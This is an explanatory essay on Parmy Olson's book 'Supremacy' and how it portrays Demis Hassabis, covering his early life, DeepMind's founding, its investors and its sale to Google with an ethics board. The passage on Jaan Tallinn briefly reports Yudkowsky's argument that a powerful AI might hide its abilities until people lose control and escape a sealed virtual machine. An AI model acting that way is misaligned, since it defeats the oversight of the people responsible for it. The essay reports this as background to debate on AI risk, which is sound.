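# Demis Hassabis and the founding of DeepMind in Parmy Olson's "Supremacy"

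## What is "Supremacy", and what does it claim about Demis Hassabis?

Demis Hassabis is a British AI researcher and entrepreneur who founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with the researcher Shane Legg and a childhood friend, Mustafa Suleyman. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the whole range of mental tasks a person can. Google bought the company in 2014 and merged it with another of its research groups, Google Brain, in 2023 to form Google DeepMind. Hassabis led the lab throughout, and in October 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In August 2026 he gave up the chief executive's title to become chairman, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then chief technology officer, took over the daily running, as Nolan reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026). Hassabis also became chief scientist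 of Alphabet, Google's parent company. *Alphabet Restructures AI Leadership; Demis Hassabis Takes Top Scientist Role* (2026), from the news agency ANI, quotes him as calling AGI "close at hand".

Parmy Olson's *Supremacy: AI, ChatGPT, and the Race That Will Change the World* is a book about Hassabis and his main rival, Sam Altman of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that made ChatGPT. Olson writes a technology column for Bloomberg from London. St. Martin's Press published the book in the United States on 10 September 2024 (Kirkus Reviews, *Supremacy*), and the Macmillan Business edition came out two days later (Pan Macmillan, *Supremacy*). That December it won the Financial Times and Schroders Business Book of the Year Award (The Bookseller, *Olson wins Financial Times and Schroders Business Book of the Year 2024*, 2024). It was the prize's twentieth winner, chosen from more than 700 entries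 (Schroders, 2025). An updated paperback with a new preface followed in July 2025 (London Review Bookshop, *Supremacy*).

The book grew partly out of a news story that Olson broke in May 2021, when she was a reporter at The Wall Street Journal. She revealed that DeepMind's managers had spent years asking Google for more independence and that Google had ended the talks. ArnoldIT's *Google DeepMind* (2021), a blog post about the scoop, quotes the print edition of 22–23 May, in which the managers were "seeking an independent legal structure" for their sensitive research. The Wall Street Journal's podcast episode *Google AI Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Gain More Autonomy* presented the story as an exclusive and dated the end of the talks to a month earlier. Olson also reported for the Journal on the bullying allegations that led DeepMind to remove Suleyman from his management post.

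In a later interview with Hendrix (2024), *The Race for AI Supremacy*, Olson described DeepMind's failed break from Google as one impetus for the book. The other was ChatGPT, and she sent her agent a proposal about a month after OpenAI released it in November 2022. The title she would have preferred reflects the same concern as the 2021 story. "If I could have named it Governance, I would've called it Governance," she told Hendrix, adding that nobody would buy a book with that name.

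### The argument

Paraphrases of the book here are based on its licensed Lithuanian edition, Olson's *Dominavimas* (2025), which is openly available in full online. All quotations come from English sources.

Olson writes that Hassabis risked the mockery of other scientists to start the first company that aimed to build AI as intelligent as a person. He wanted to use it to discover how life began, what reality is, and how to cure diseases. Altman founded OpenAI a few years later with the same goal, but he wanted to use the technology to spread wealth and raise everyone's standard of living. Both men believed at first that companies like Google and Microsoft should not fully control such a technology, because those companies put profit ahead of the good of humanity.

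So each tried to design a legal structure that would keep his lab answerable to the public. Altman set up OpenAI as a nonprofit. Hassabis and his co-founders asked for an ethics and safety board, which would have had some independent members and legal control over any AGI they built. Later they asked for a spin-out, which would have made DeepMind a separate organisation with its own board, still funded by Google. Olson told Hendrix that the two founders' worry was "not about killer robots, but about this corporate control of AI".

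But each man also wanted to get there first, and that took money, data, scarce researchers and enormous computing power. A single specialised chip could cost up to $40,000 when Olson was writing, and a competitive model needed thousands of them. The companies that had that many chips were the ones the founders had meant to keep at a distance. Hassabis took Google's resources and Altman took Microsoft's, and the oversight structures they had planned failed. The two companies then rushed AI products to the public with almost no regulatory oversight, and came out stronger. In *AI’s Journey from Good Intentions to Supremacy and Exploitation*, her short summary of the book, Olson writes that "both Sam and Demis would fail" in their attempt to keep AI away from profit-seeking companies.

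Olson draws a parallel with the contest between Thomas Edison and George Westinghouse to supply America with electricity. Westinghouse's more efficient system became the standard, but in Olson's account the lasting winner was a corporation, General Electric. She compares Google and Microsoft to General Electric. She also illustrates the point with Hassabis's own working life. By early 2024 he was managing all of Google's AI work, and his research staff had grown from about 400 to more than 5,000. The questions about the universe that had drawn him to AGI had become something he worked on at home, late at night, in what little spare time he had.

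The term AGI is important to this story, but Olson uses it loosely. She defined it to Hendrix as AI "as capable as the human brain", and in another interview that month, with the podcast Keen On America, as AI "that surpasses our brains". The second definition is closer to what the field calls superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. The difference matters for judging the founders. A product about as capable as a skilled employee raises familiar questions about monopoly, but a worry about one company owning something far beyond human ability largely explains why Hassabis and his colleagues spent years working with lawyers on a structure for a technology that did not exist.

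Olson is not entirely consistent about how much the two men were responsible for the outcome. In the prologue she blames naivety and ego as well as the companies, and adds that keeping to ethical principles inside the bubble of Silicon Valley is practically impossible. In interviews she emphasizes how hard it was to resist that environment. "I don't see any real Machiavellian intent", she told Hendrix, and to Keen On America she described a "force of gravity" around big technology companies that sucked in whatever the founders were trying to build. She is much harsher in the closing chapters, where she writes that the two men gave up chasing utopia and scientific discovery and chose prestige and money, and that the true danger lay less in AI itself than in the whims of the people in charge of it.

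Both explanations can be true, since founders can still make choices despite the strong pull of large companies. But blaming the founders' character suggests that the world needs better founders, while blaming that pull suggests doing something about the companies' size. Olson places her hopes in the second remedy. She told Hendrix that breaking up Google might lead to a more competitive market, and that fines had not worked.

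Olson's supporting cases lead to the same conclusion, and neither involves Hassabis's or Altman's ego. Neeva, a search company that a former Google advertising executive started in 2019, released an AI tool for summarising results before Google did, but closed within months because it could not loosen Google's hold on users. Suleyman's later company, Inflection, raised more than $1.5 billion under a charter that committed it to the public interest, and Microsoft then hired most of its team.

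Olson is careful not to claim that independence would have gone well. In the last chapter, she asks whether DeepMind and OpenAI should have stayed independent, with trustees in control, and answers that this had risks too. Altman learned this when OpenAI's board, which was supposed to put humanity's interests first, fired him in November 2023, though he was back within days. She also reports Suleyman's view that large companies may be more trustworthy than small ones because they answer publicly to shareholders and staff. She objects that the duty to shareholders is the problem. Revenue has to grow every quarter, and when it stalls, the share price falls and executives and employees start to leave. When Hendrix asked whether the founders could ever have kept their ethical vision, Olson said she thought the result might have been "inevitable" in the world as it is.

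That makes the thesis hard to test. If nobody could have resisted the pull, then what Hassabis wanted, signed or gave up explains very little, and a biography is an odd way to make the case. Andrew Hill, the Financial Times journalist who organises the book prize, puts her argument more modestly in Five Books' *Books by Parmy Olson*. He says the two men had the vision and the ability to realise it, and corporate interests "corralled" them. On that reading, a biographer can still explain how those interests corralled each man.

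### Hassabis and Altman compared

The Los Angeles Times (2024) described the core of the book as a "Parallel Lives"-style dual biography, after Plutarch's paired lives of Greeks and Romans. The pairing is part of Olson's argument, because if two men with very different temperaments, on different continents, end up in the same position, the cause probably lies outside their temperaments. Olson draws the contrast sharply, and this argument gives her a reason to do so.

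In Olson's account, Hassabis wants scientific prestige. She told Keen On America, a few weeks after he won a Nobel Prize, that he had hoped for one for years and that, in meetings with his engineers, he used to define success as "winning 2 or 3 Nobel Prizes over the next ten years". She called this a concrete metric inside the company, but did not say in the interview who had described those meetings to her. She sees Altman as a businessman, "someone who really wants to grow his power and influence".

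The two companies resembled their leaders. DeepMind was hierarchical, and researchers with doctorates were its "rockstars", who got time with Hassabis when people without that status mostly did not. OpenAI was flatter, and Altman filled it with engineers, hackers and former founders from Y Combinator, the start-up programme he had once run. Olson's *Book Extract*, a passage reprinted in English by the magazine Outlook Business, describes Altman working on a laptop in the open-plan office, where anyone could message him, and spending about 30 percent of his time on recruiting. Hassabis "tended to be holed up in an office or meeting room", behind managers and gatekeepers. The description of Altman comes from former employees, whom Olson quotes, but the passage gives no source for its less flattering description of Hassabis.

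The difference extended to technical strategy. Hassabis wanted to approach AGI by several routes and especially liked games, training his systems by having them play chess, Go or StarCraft. DeepMind's victory at Go, an ancient board game far more complex than chess, impressed scientists most of all. OpenAI concentrated on one route, the large language model, which learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and released it through a web page that anybody could use. Olson told Keen On America that Suleyman had seen the promise of language models a couple of years before ChatGPT, and that this caused some tension with Hassabis. If she is right, the taste for prestige led the lab with the head start to put less effort into the technology that set off the race.

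I would not be the first reader to find this contrast tidier than the scenes around it.

The same extract shows Hassabis the scientist as a hard-nosed competitor. He could offer recruits far more cash than Altman, plus Google stock, and was known to email OpenAI's leaders to remind them of it. OpenAI's managers showed the emails to engineers they were courting, as proof that he took them seriously. The book also suggests that Hassabis is interested in power. Olson reports speculation among current and former Google staff that he might one day run Alphabet, and quotes a former Google executive who wonders whether that had always been his plan. His move to the chairmanship in 2026 has made it look less likely that he will run Alphabet, and the executive was only guessing about his plan.

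### What the portrait rests on

Olson's note on sources explains that when a person says or recalls something in the present tense, the words come from her own interviews, and it lists Hassabis and Altman among her interviewees. Quotations in the past tense generally come from elsewhere. By that rule, Hassabis's remarks about his late-night physics come from her interviews, but his best-known line, about solving intelligence first and everything else afterwards, comes from another source. Translation may have changed some tenses. Legg also spoke to Olson. She said on Keen On America that he told her the founders met in an Italian restaurant near University College London because they felt they could not discuss AGI at the university.

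Many of the others are anonymous, described only as former employees or people who know the subject, because speaking out could have consequences for them. This is normal in reporting on technology companies, and some of what Olson learned this way, especially about the spin-out, would have been hard to get otherwise. But relying on these sources biases the sample, because people who will spend hours telling a reporter about a failed bid for independence are likely to include many who were disappointed that it failed. In her acknowledgements, Olson thanks people who work at technology and AI companies and former employees of OpenAI and DeepMind, including senior executives, for sharing their unease about the technology giants' hold on AI, and hopes the book conveys that unease. She also credits two outsiders, Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation and the venture capitalist Roelof Botha,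 with helping her conclude that the dominance of a few companies is bad for society and for business.

The rest comes from published work, which she lists chapter by chapter. For DeepMind's years with Google, she draws on earlier accounts, including Hal Hodson's 2019 article for The Economist, Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* and Suleyman's own *The Coming Wave*. For Hassabis's youth, she relies heavily on interviews he gave to broadcasters and podcasters between 2017 and 2023. He was already famous by then and had a company mission to explain, and memories recounted in those circumstances tend to fit the mission. A few of the listed sources predate DeepMind, including the columns he wrote for the games magazine Edge between 1998 and 2000, while he was running his first company, and a 2003 review of that company's game Republic.

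## How does the book explain his aim to "solve intelligence"?

Olson traces Hassabis's aim to "solve intelligence" to chess. He could beat his father and uncle at four, and at eight he spent his tournament winnings on a ZX Spectrum, an early home computer that plugged into a television. He learned to program it from books. He would set it a calculation before bed, and by morning it had finished. Olson writes that the machine became a kind of extension of his mind, and she explains much of what he did afterwards as an attempt to extend his mind further.

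Hassabis gave up competitive chess at eleven, after a tournament in Liechtenstein. He was ranked second in the world among players under fourteen at the time. Ten hours into a game with the Danish champion, he had a king and queen against a king, rook, bishop and knight. Exhausted and expecting to lose, he resigned. The Dane asked him why and showed him a move that would have drawn the game. Hassabis looked around the hall full of gifted players and decided that the tournament was a waste of their minds.

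At sixteen, Hassabis found the larger problem that he wanted such minds to work on when he read *Dreams of a Final Theory*, the physicist Steven Weinberg's account of the search for a few equations that would explain all the fundamental forces of nature. He was shocked at how little progress physicists had made. He thought they needed help, and that a computer cleverer than he was might provide it. He had considered studying physics but chose computer science because it might let him build the most important scientific tool of all.

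Both stories imply that the hardest problems remain unsolved for lack of intelligence. If that is true, a machine that supplies intelligence is worth more than progress on any single problem, so it makes sense to build it first. Weinberg's book is an odd source for this idea, though. He thought physics also lacked experimental evidence, and he wrote partly to win support for a giant particle accelerator in Texas, which more intelligence could not have replaced.

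### God games and Elixir

Hassabis's other passion was the god game, a video game in which the player shapes a whole simulated world instead of steering one character. His favourite was *Populous*, where the player is a deity who levels land so that followers can build houses on it. He liked how the world changed in response to his play. Olson connects this to his aim to "solve intelligence", because if a computer could reproduce the world faithfully enough, a very intelligent program could look in the simulation for solutions that people could then apply in the real world.

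Hassabis entered a competition for a job at Bullfrog Productions, the company that made *Populous*, and lost. He then rang the company to ask for a week's work experience, which led to a summer job when he was fifteen. Cambridge accepted him at sixteen but told him to wait a year, which he spent at Bullfrog, living in a YMCA hostel and working for its founder, Peter Molyneux. Molyneux wanted to make a game about running an amusement park. The rest of the team preferred games with swords and fighting, so he and Hassabis built *Theme Park* with the help of a few artists. Players had to hire enough mechanics to keep the rides going, negotiate with striking staff, and cater to visitors who ranged from impulsive spenders to thrifty ones. By Olson's figures, the game sold fifteen million copies, three times as many as *Populous*.

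By Olson's account of his ages, Hassabis was working at Bullfrog before he read Weinberg, so he found his grand reason for making games after he had started making them. Molyneux, a more independent witness to those years than Hassabis himself, remembers a teenager who wanted to know why the industry called simple programs "artificial intelligence". In breaks from work the two of them imagined machines that would write music and poetry, and Hassabis said he expected AI to overtake people and become conscious in about ten years. His interest in AI was therefore early and real, and so was his optimism. Some twenty years later he was telling DeepMind's staff that AGI would take five years.

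After Cambridge he went back to work for Molyneux, found the pace too slow, and left to start his own company, Elixir Studios. He planned to make it a success, sell it, and found an AI company with the proceeds. Elixir's main project was *Republic: The Revolution*, a political simulation in which players try to overthrow a totalitarian regime in an invented East European state. Most god games had no more than one or two thousand characters. Hassabis wanted a million, each living a separate and believable life, and a world where players could zoom from a satellite view of a city down to the petal of a flower on a balcony.

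The result was dull. Developers usually make a good game by building a basic version with all the main elements, then playing it thousands of times and improving it. Elixir worked on *Republic* for five years but spent four of them on the technology, which left too little time for this. Joe McDonagh, its chief designer, told Olson that games depend on engagement and feeling, and that *Republic* had neither. Critics found it too complicated and it sold poorly. Hassabis admits that it was too ambitious for its time and that he was in too much of a hurry to make a technical and artistic statement. A second game, *Evil Genius*, was wittier but not a big hit, and he closed the company in 2005. When he rang McDonagh a few years later to say he was starting a company called DeepMind, McDonagh decided he did not want to go through it all again.

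The lesson Olson draws from Elixir's failure is that Hassabis should have used games to make better AI, rather than using AI to make better games. This neatly connects Elixir to DeepMind, and it describes what DeepMind went on to do. But Hassabis had meant to start an AI company all along, so the failure changed his method more than his aim.

Olson's account of *Republic* supports a second lesson, about feedback, at least as well. Elixir's programmers worked for years on impressive technology before finding out whether anyone would enjoy using it. She later describes Suleyman arguing that DeepMind should release its systems early and improve them by learning from the real world, while Hassabis preferred to set a distant goal and work towards it, as he would in chess.

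### Memory and imagination

A few months after Elixir closed, Hassabis began a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London. He reasoned that the brain is the only proof that general intelligence is possible, so anyone who wants to build it should learn how the brain works. He believed that a computer could in principle reproduce most of what the brain does.

Olson summarises Hassabis's doctorate in two paragraphs. Scientists had thought that the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, mainly processed memories. Hassabis used brain scans to show that it is also active when people imagine things. Remembering is therefore partly an act of imagination, in which the brain rebuilds a scene instead of retrieving a stored copy.

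That is a fair account of the idea, but it omits his most telling experiment, which did not rely on scans of people imagining things. In *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007) studied five patients with amnesia and damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain, along with ten matched healthy people. They gave everyone ten short cues, such as a beach, a pub or a possible Christmas, and asked them to imagine being in each scene and describe it aloud, inventing it rather than recalling a memory. On a 0 to 60 scale of richness, the patients averaged about 28 and the healthy group about 45.

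The patients' scenes were fragmented. They mentioned fewer objects and sensations, and above all they had trouble fitting things together in one space. Yet they found the task no harder than the other participants did, and rated their scenes about as vivid. To test whether the patients had simply forgotten what a beach or a market contains, the researchers gave one of them relevant pictures, sounds and smells, but his scores did not improve.

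The study of patients is better evidence than Olson makes it sound, because patients with a damaged hippocampus show what goes wrong without it, while a scan can show that the region is active when somebody imagines a scene. The conclusion is also narrower than hers. Hassabis and colleagues suggested that the hippocampus may provide the spatial setting that holds a scene together. Olson has some basis for mentioning scans, since *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior* cites a separate imaging study by Hassabis and others alongside the one on patients.

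One of the five patients was an exception, imagining scenes as well as the healthy group did despite severe amnesia. In *Imagining fictitious and future experiences*, Maguire, Vargha-Khadem and Hassabis (2010) followed up his case and found a second man with a similar profile. Both had lost half the volume of each hippocampus, but scans showed activity in the remaining tissue, which may be why the first could still imagine scenes. The general link between hippocampal damage and impaired imagination has held up. *Imagination as a fundamental function of the hippocampus*, a later review, describes many patients with such damage who have severe trouble imagining the future or inventing events, though it still treats a shared mechanism for memory and imagination as a possibility.

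Hassabis thought the brain also used this scene-building to plan and navigate. On that view, a person who plans is running a small simulation, which is close to what he had wanted from god games.

It is unclear whether any of this helped him build AI. Olson compares researchers who copied the brain with the inventors who tried to fly by imitating birds. Her strongest evidence comes from Andrew Ng, the Stanford professor who started Google Brain in 2011 with a proposal inspired by neuroscience. He told her that copying biology too closely had been a mistake. Making the networks bigger did work.

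### Three founders and a slogan

Shane Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, and his supervisor suggested that he talk to Hassabis. At 27, Legg had read a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil that convinced him computing power and data would keep growing until machines overtook people, probably around 2030. When the researcher Ben Goertzel needed a title for a book about AI with human abilities, Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence", which became the field's name.

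Mustafa Suleyman came from politics and philosophy. He had dropped out of Oxford, started a firm that settled disputes, and wanted to use technology against problems such as poverty and climate change. He was a friend of Hassabis's younger brother George, and he and the brothers had once played in a poker tournament in Las Vegas, sharing tactics and winnings. Hassabis invited him to lunchtime meetings at University College London, and DeepMind's three founders were soon talking over lunch at Carluccio's, a nearby Italian restaurant.

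Hassabis and Legg considered doing the work at a university but decided against it, because academics spent more than half their time applying for grants and few universities had enough computing power. Hassabis thought they would be in their fifties before they got the resources they needed. Legg remembers that every professor Hassabis consulted told him not to even think about it. In 2010 they set up a company instead, in an attic office opposite the university, and hired one of Elixir's best programmers.

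Olson gives each founder a different motive. Legg spent time with people who wanted humans and AGI to become as closely connected as possible, and former colleagues say he was attracted to transhumanism, the belief that technology will let people outgrow their physical and mental limits. Suleyman wanted to fix society. Hassabis wanted to make fundamental discoveries about the universe, and he hoped AI would answer the questions of, in Olson's words, "where humans had come from and what their purpose was" (quoted in Publishers Weekly, 2024).

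Hassabis and Suleyman soon argued over this difference. Suleyman wanted Hassabis to read *The Ingenuity Gap*, in which the Canadian academic Thomas Homer-Dixon argues that modern problems have become too complex for people to solve without new inventions. Hassabis told Suleyman he was missing the bigger picture, according to someone who overheard them. In Hassabis's slogan for investors, the company's purpose was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. One day when Hassabis was out of the office, Suleyman asked an early employee to change the second half to making the world a better place. Hassabis had the same employee change it back.

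The "everything else" in Hassabis's version includes the world's problems, but his version leaves the use of AGI open until somebody has built it, while Suleyman's commits the company to a purpose from the start. They also disagreed about timing. If AGI is coming soon and can solve anything, working on today's problems is a distraction. But a company that puts those problems off may never get to them if AGI comes late, or if the obstacle to ending poverty is politics rather than a lack of intelligence.

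Olson overstates the contrast when she writes that Hassabis saw climate change as humanity's fate and thought it pointless to work on present problems. She gives no source for this, and it does not fit well with her remark to Keen On America that he would often talk in interviews about AGI "curing cancer or solving climate change". He may have spoken differently in private, or changed his mind. By 2017, DeepMind was publicly describing its mission as solving AI for the sake of both science and humanity, which restored something like Suleyman's half of the slogan.

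### Games against language models

DeepMind turned the lesson Olson draws from Elixir into a research method. Its early systems used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and gets a numerical reward when it does well. Games suit this method because they have fixed rules and a score, and a program can play them repeatedly. In *Breakout*, an old Atari game, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. After about two hours of practice, DeepMind's program had learned to aim the ball so that it broke through several layers.

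The method's greatest success came in March 2016, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one. Go has about 10<sup>170</sup> possible positions, far more than the number of atoms in the visible universe, so no computer can search them all. In the second game AlphaGo placed a stone so strangely that one commentator thought its operator had clicked on the wrong spot. About a hundred moves later that stone joined with others, and Lee eventually resigned. Hassabis saw the beginnings of creativity in the move.

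Olson thinks this route had a drawback, because OpenAI was turning to language models while DeepMind was winning at games. DeepMind could have afforded to try both, since it spent more than $440 million on salaries and computing in 2017, while OpenAI spent about $30 million.

But the chapters on OpenAI make Hassabis's choice look less like a personal blind spot. OpenAI also spent its first years on games and simulations, partly because Elon Musk, its main backer, wanted it to match DeepMind. Alec Radford, one of the few people there who took language seriously, experimented for nearly six months with little success, even after he trained one model on two billion Reddit comments. He then turned to the transformer, a design that lets a program process many words at once instead of one after another. Google researchers had invented it in 2017 to improve translation. Radford and his colleagues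 adapted it to generate text and made more progress in two weeks than in the previous two years.

Google had the same invention and its own chatbot, Meena, which its researchers had trained on forty billion words of online conversation. Executives refused to release it because they feared it would harm the company's reputation and advertising business. So even if Hassabis had loved language models, OpenAI might still have reached the public first. Olson can fairly say that he put most of DeepMind's effort into worlds with rules and scores, which had occupied him since childhood, and that the next breakthrough came from ordinary text.

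### Was he looking for God?

The boldest part of Olson's explanation is religious. Hassabis's mother, a devout Baptist, often took the children to church in Hendon on Sundays, and Olson writes that he became fascinated by religion and began to wonder whether science could help in the search for God. Several people who knew or worked with him remember him as a practising Christian, and one of them says Hassabis wanted to build AGI mainly to find God. A colleague from DeepMind's first days recalls long discussions about whether a machine could replay the development of the universe and show where people came from and what God is. Olson names neither of the last two sources, and they could be the same person.

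Olson also writes that in 2023, researchers at the University of Virginia surveyed more than 50,000 people in 21 countries and found that those who believed in God, or often thought about God, were more willing to trust advice from AI systems such as ChatGPT. The researchers attributed this to humility and a sharper sense of human weakness. But the survey was about trusting AI's advice, not building AI, and an average over thousands of people is very weak evidence of why Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010.

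Hassabis himself was more guarded when Olson asked whether he believed in God. He said that the universe was full of mystery but that he would not claim to believe in a traditional God. Einstein, he noted, had believed in the God of Spinoza, the seventeenth-century philosopher who identified God with nature, and he said his own answer would probably be similar. On that view, science is a way of investigating the mystery.

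Olson takes this much further, suggesting that AGI might uncover evidence of a higher power, and that if the universe turned out to be a simulation, its programmer would be the divine being. These speculations do not follow from what Hassabis told her. Spinoza's God is the laws of nature, not a person who made the world and might leave traces in it. Someone who holds this view and wants to understand those laws is doing what physicists do anyway. The colleagues may well be right that Hassabis talked about God a lot and that faith mattered to him when he was younger. But his wish for a final theory is not evidence of faith, because Weinberg, whose book gave him the idea, was an atheist.

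## How does the book present his attitude to AI danger and the sale to Google?

Hassabis believed that AGI would solve humanity's biggest problems, but several of DeepMind's first investors feared that it would be a greater problem than any of them. He had little choice of backers. British investors offered between £20,000 and £50,000 for a stake, which was not enough to pay good researchers, let alone buy their computers, so the founders looked to Silicon Valley.

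### The first investors

Peter Thiel, a billionaire who had co-founded PayPal, wanted AGI soon. He backed the Singularity Summit, an annual conference about the moment when machines overtake people, and worried that this moment would come too late to save the world from economic decline. Legg had an invitation to speak there in 2010 and persuaded the organisers to give half of his slot to Hassabis, so that Thiel would hear about AGI from a former chess champion. Thiel was not in the room, but Olson writes that the founders then got into a party at his house. Hassabis knew that Thiel had been a strong junior chess player, and told him that chess had lasted for centuries because the knight and the bishop were so well balanced. Thiel asked him to come back the next day with a proper pitch, and invested £1.4 million. According to Hodson's 2019 article *DeepMind and Google*, which Olson lists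 among her sources, DeepMind raised £2 million, so Thiel supplied most of it.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped create Skype, wanted DeepMind to be careful. In 2009 he discovered LessWrong, an online forum founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a sufficiently capable AI might hide its abilities until people could no longer control it. Tallinn met Yudkowsky and asked why researchers could not keep such an AI in a virtual machine, sealed off from other computers. Yudkowsky replied that every program runs on physical hardware, and that a powerful AI would find some way to affect that hardware. Two years later Tallinn heard Hassabis speak in Oxford and became an investor in DeepMind, partly for profit and partly to watch what it was doing. He pressed the company to hire a team to work on keeping AI in line with human values.

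Elon Musk met Hassabis in 2012 and invited him to the headquarters of SpaceX, his rocket company. In the canteen they argued over whether colonising Mars or building advanced AI would matter more to history. Musk said people would need Mars as a refuge if AI got out of control. Hassabis answered with a smile that AI would be able to follow them there. Musk did not find this funny, but he invested too. Olson traces Musk's fears to *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. That book came out in the summer of 2014, after the sale to Google, so it cannot be the source of his fears in this period, though he may have known Bostrom's earlier work.

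Olson thinks these investments put Hassabis in an awkward position. He was grateful to Tallinn and Musk for their money, but she writes that he rejected their scenarios of a superintelligence threatening or destroying humanity.

Olson gives little evidence for her claim that Hassabis did not expect AI to escape human control. The closest thing to a source is Tallinn, who knew that Hassabis was less worried about catastrophic risk than he was himself. But Tallinn had by then accepted some of Yudkowsky's most extreme forecasts, so Hassabis could have worried less than Tallinn and still worried a good deal. Hassabis told Olson that he thought OpenAI was naive to plan to give its technology away, because people with bad intentions might use it. At a tense lunch with Altman and his colleagues, around the time OpenAI was preparing to release its language model GPT-3, he asked why they were letting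 the public have such systems at all. These remarks concern misuse, so they are compatible with Olson's claim.

Hassabis's plan for the last stage of the work suggests that he did see danger in AI. When AGI, his life's ambition, was close, he intended to stop improving DeepMind's models and invite the world's best scientists and mathematicians to analyse them in minute detail and find ways to contain them. He compared this to assembling the Avengers, the team of superheroes, and suggested the mathematician Terence Tao as a recruit. He seems to have regarded catastrophic risk as a difficult technical problem that very clever people could solve when the time came. Suleyman objected that this put too much trust in numbers and theory, and that AI would be safe only if people governed it.

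The plan's obvious weakness is that DeepMind would have to be far enough ahead of its rivals to pause without being overtaken, and its owner would have to let it stop.

### Facebook, Tesla and Google

DeepMind was short of money. The founders tried building a website that gave fashion advice, and Hassabis asked some former Elixir colleagues to make a game about astronauts racing to the Moon. Meanwhile, DeepMind's researchers were becoming more expensive to keep. In 2012 a team led by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton won ImageNet, an image recognition contest, by a wide margin. The team used deep learning, which trains networks with many layers on large amounts of data. Legg told Olson that only a few dozen people specialised in the method and that quite a lot of them worked at DeepMind. Hassabis paid them about $100,000 a year. Google and Facebook offered several times as much, and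 famous executives personally telephoned the researchers. One former member of the team said that DeepMind had to sell or its rivals would have torn it to pieces.

Hassabis said publicly that the company would stay independent for another twenty years, but by Olson's account he was privately tired of raising money and frustrated that he had so little time for research.

Hodson, by contrast, writes that Hassabis "didn't need to sell", because DeepMind had plenty of cash and a plan to fund its research by designing games. Olson treats the same plan as one of the company's more muddled ideas, and her source on the salaries, Legg, spoke on the record. Hassabis refused to speak to Hodson, whose sources were mostly anonymous. The two accounts can mostly be reconciled, because a company can have enough cash to pay its staff this year and still be unable to match an offer of three times their salary.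 DeepMind was probably not about to go bankrupt, but Hassabis wanted to be the first to build AGI, and he could not do that if his researchers left.

Facebook made the first offer, which was $800 million, according to someone who knew the terms, not counting the bonuses that founders usually receive for staying on. Facebook earned nearly all its revenue from advertising and wanted better systems for keeping people on its sites. DeepMind's founders worried about what such a company would do with AGI, and did not think a promise to behave well would be enough.

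Suleyman, who had worked with nonprofit organisations, proposed the ethics and safety board. It would check that DeepMind developed AI safely and ethically, whereas an ordinary company board represents shareholders and checks that the business is growing. Hassabis and Legg opposed the idea at first, but Suleyman persuaded them. Hassabis then told Zuckerberg that he would sell only if Facebook accepted the board and gave it control over any superintelligence that DeepMind might create. Zuckerberg refused, and the talks collapsed.

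Musk offered to buy DeepMind with Tesla shares. The founders did not want the shares, and they did not trust him with AGI.

Then Larry Page, Google's co-founder and chief executive, wrote to Hassabis. Page's father had been a computer scientist who worked on AI, and Page told Hassabis he had thought of Google as an AI company from the beginning. Hassabis felt he had found someone who shared his ambition. He also knew Google already had hundreds of AI engineers and could hire his staff or build AGI without him if he said no.

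Late in 2013 Page flew to London, where the founders showed him their game-playing program and explained how the same method might teach a robot to find its way around a house. As conditions of a sale, Hassabis required that Google never use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that Google's leaders sign an agreement placing any future AGI under an ethics board. After months of negotiation Google accepted the board and bought DeepMind for $650 million, which was $150 million less than Facebook had offered.

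Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Hodson gives that month and a price of $600 million, and Olson's book also gives 2014. Olson said 2015 in her interview with Keen On America, evidently by mistake.

Olson is less clear about the military condition. She reports that Hassabis demanded it, but she mentions only the board in her account of the signing. The question matters more now than when she wrote, because in April 2026 Google signed a deal that lets the American military use its technology. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that several employees have publicly said they resigned over the deal. The 2026 commentary *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* calls this "a cautionary tale", because Hassabis had sold the company on condition that this would not happen.

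### Legal control over AGI

A company that buys all of another company's shares normally gets control of everything that company owns, including whatever its researchers invent later. DeepMind's founders wanted an exception for AGI, which did not exist yet. Google would own DeepMind and could profit from its other work, but if DeepMind built AGI, the board would decide how anyone used it.

Hodson, who revealed the contract in 2019, says it was called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. Senior London barristers drew it up, and both companies signed it in the year before the sale was completed. According to his source, it gave the board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it appeared, and stopped Google from taking over that intellectual property on its own. On paper, Google could have been the technology's sole owner and still have needed permission to sell it. This arrangement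 was much stronger than an advisory panel, whose advice a company can ignore.

Neither Hodson nor Olson explains who would have decided whether a system counted as AGI, although the contract would have depended on that decision. Olson's loose use of the term makes this harder to work out. Google could have avoided the board for years by maintaining that DeepMind's latest system was not yet AGI. OpenAI faced the same problem when it took money from Microsoft in 2019, and it let the board of its own nonprofit decide when it had reached AGI and Microsoft's rights should end.

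The board met once, about a year after the sale, at SpaceX. Olson lists ten people at the meeting: the three founders, Musk, Page, Sundar Pichai (then a senior Google executive), Google's chief lawyer Kent Walker, the investor Reid Hoffman, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, and Peter Dayan. The group was not very independent, since six of the ten worked for DeepMind or Google and Dayan had supervised Hassabis's postdoctoral research.

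The meeting went smoothly. Soon afterwards Google told the founders that it no longer wanted the board, saying that some members had conflicts of interest and that the arrangement was legally impossible. Some board members thought these reasons were absurd and suspected that Google did not want to give up a profitable technology. The first reason had some basis, since Musk was planning to support other AI projects and by the end of 2015 had helped to found OpenAI. But Google could have replaced a member who had a conflict of interest without abolishing the board. Google's lawyers had also spent months negotiating the agreement, and could have been expected to notice earlier if it was legally impossible.

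Olson told Keen On America that the board "never actually happened", which is a little stronger than her account of the meeting. It is also hard to reconcile with Hodson, who wrote four years after the meeting as if the board still existed, with all three founders on it. The contract may have remained in force after the board stopped meeting, but neither writer says so, and the contract is not public.

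### The spin-out

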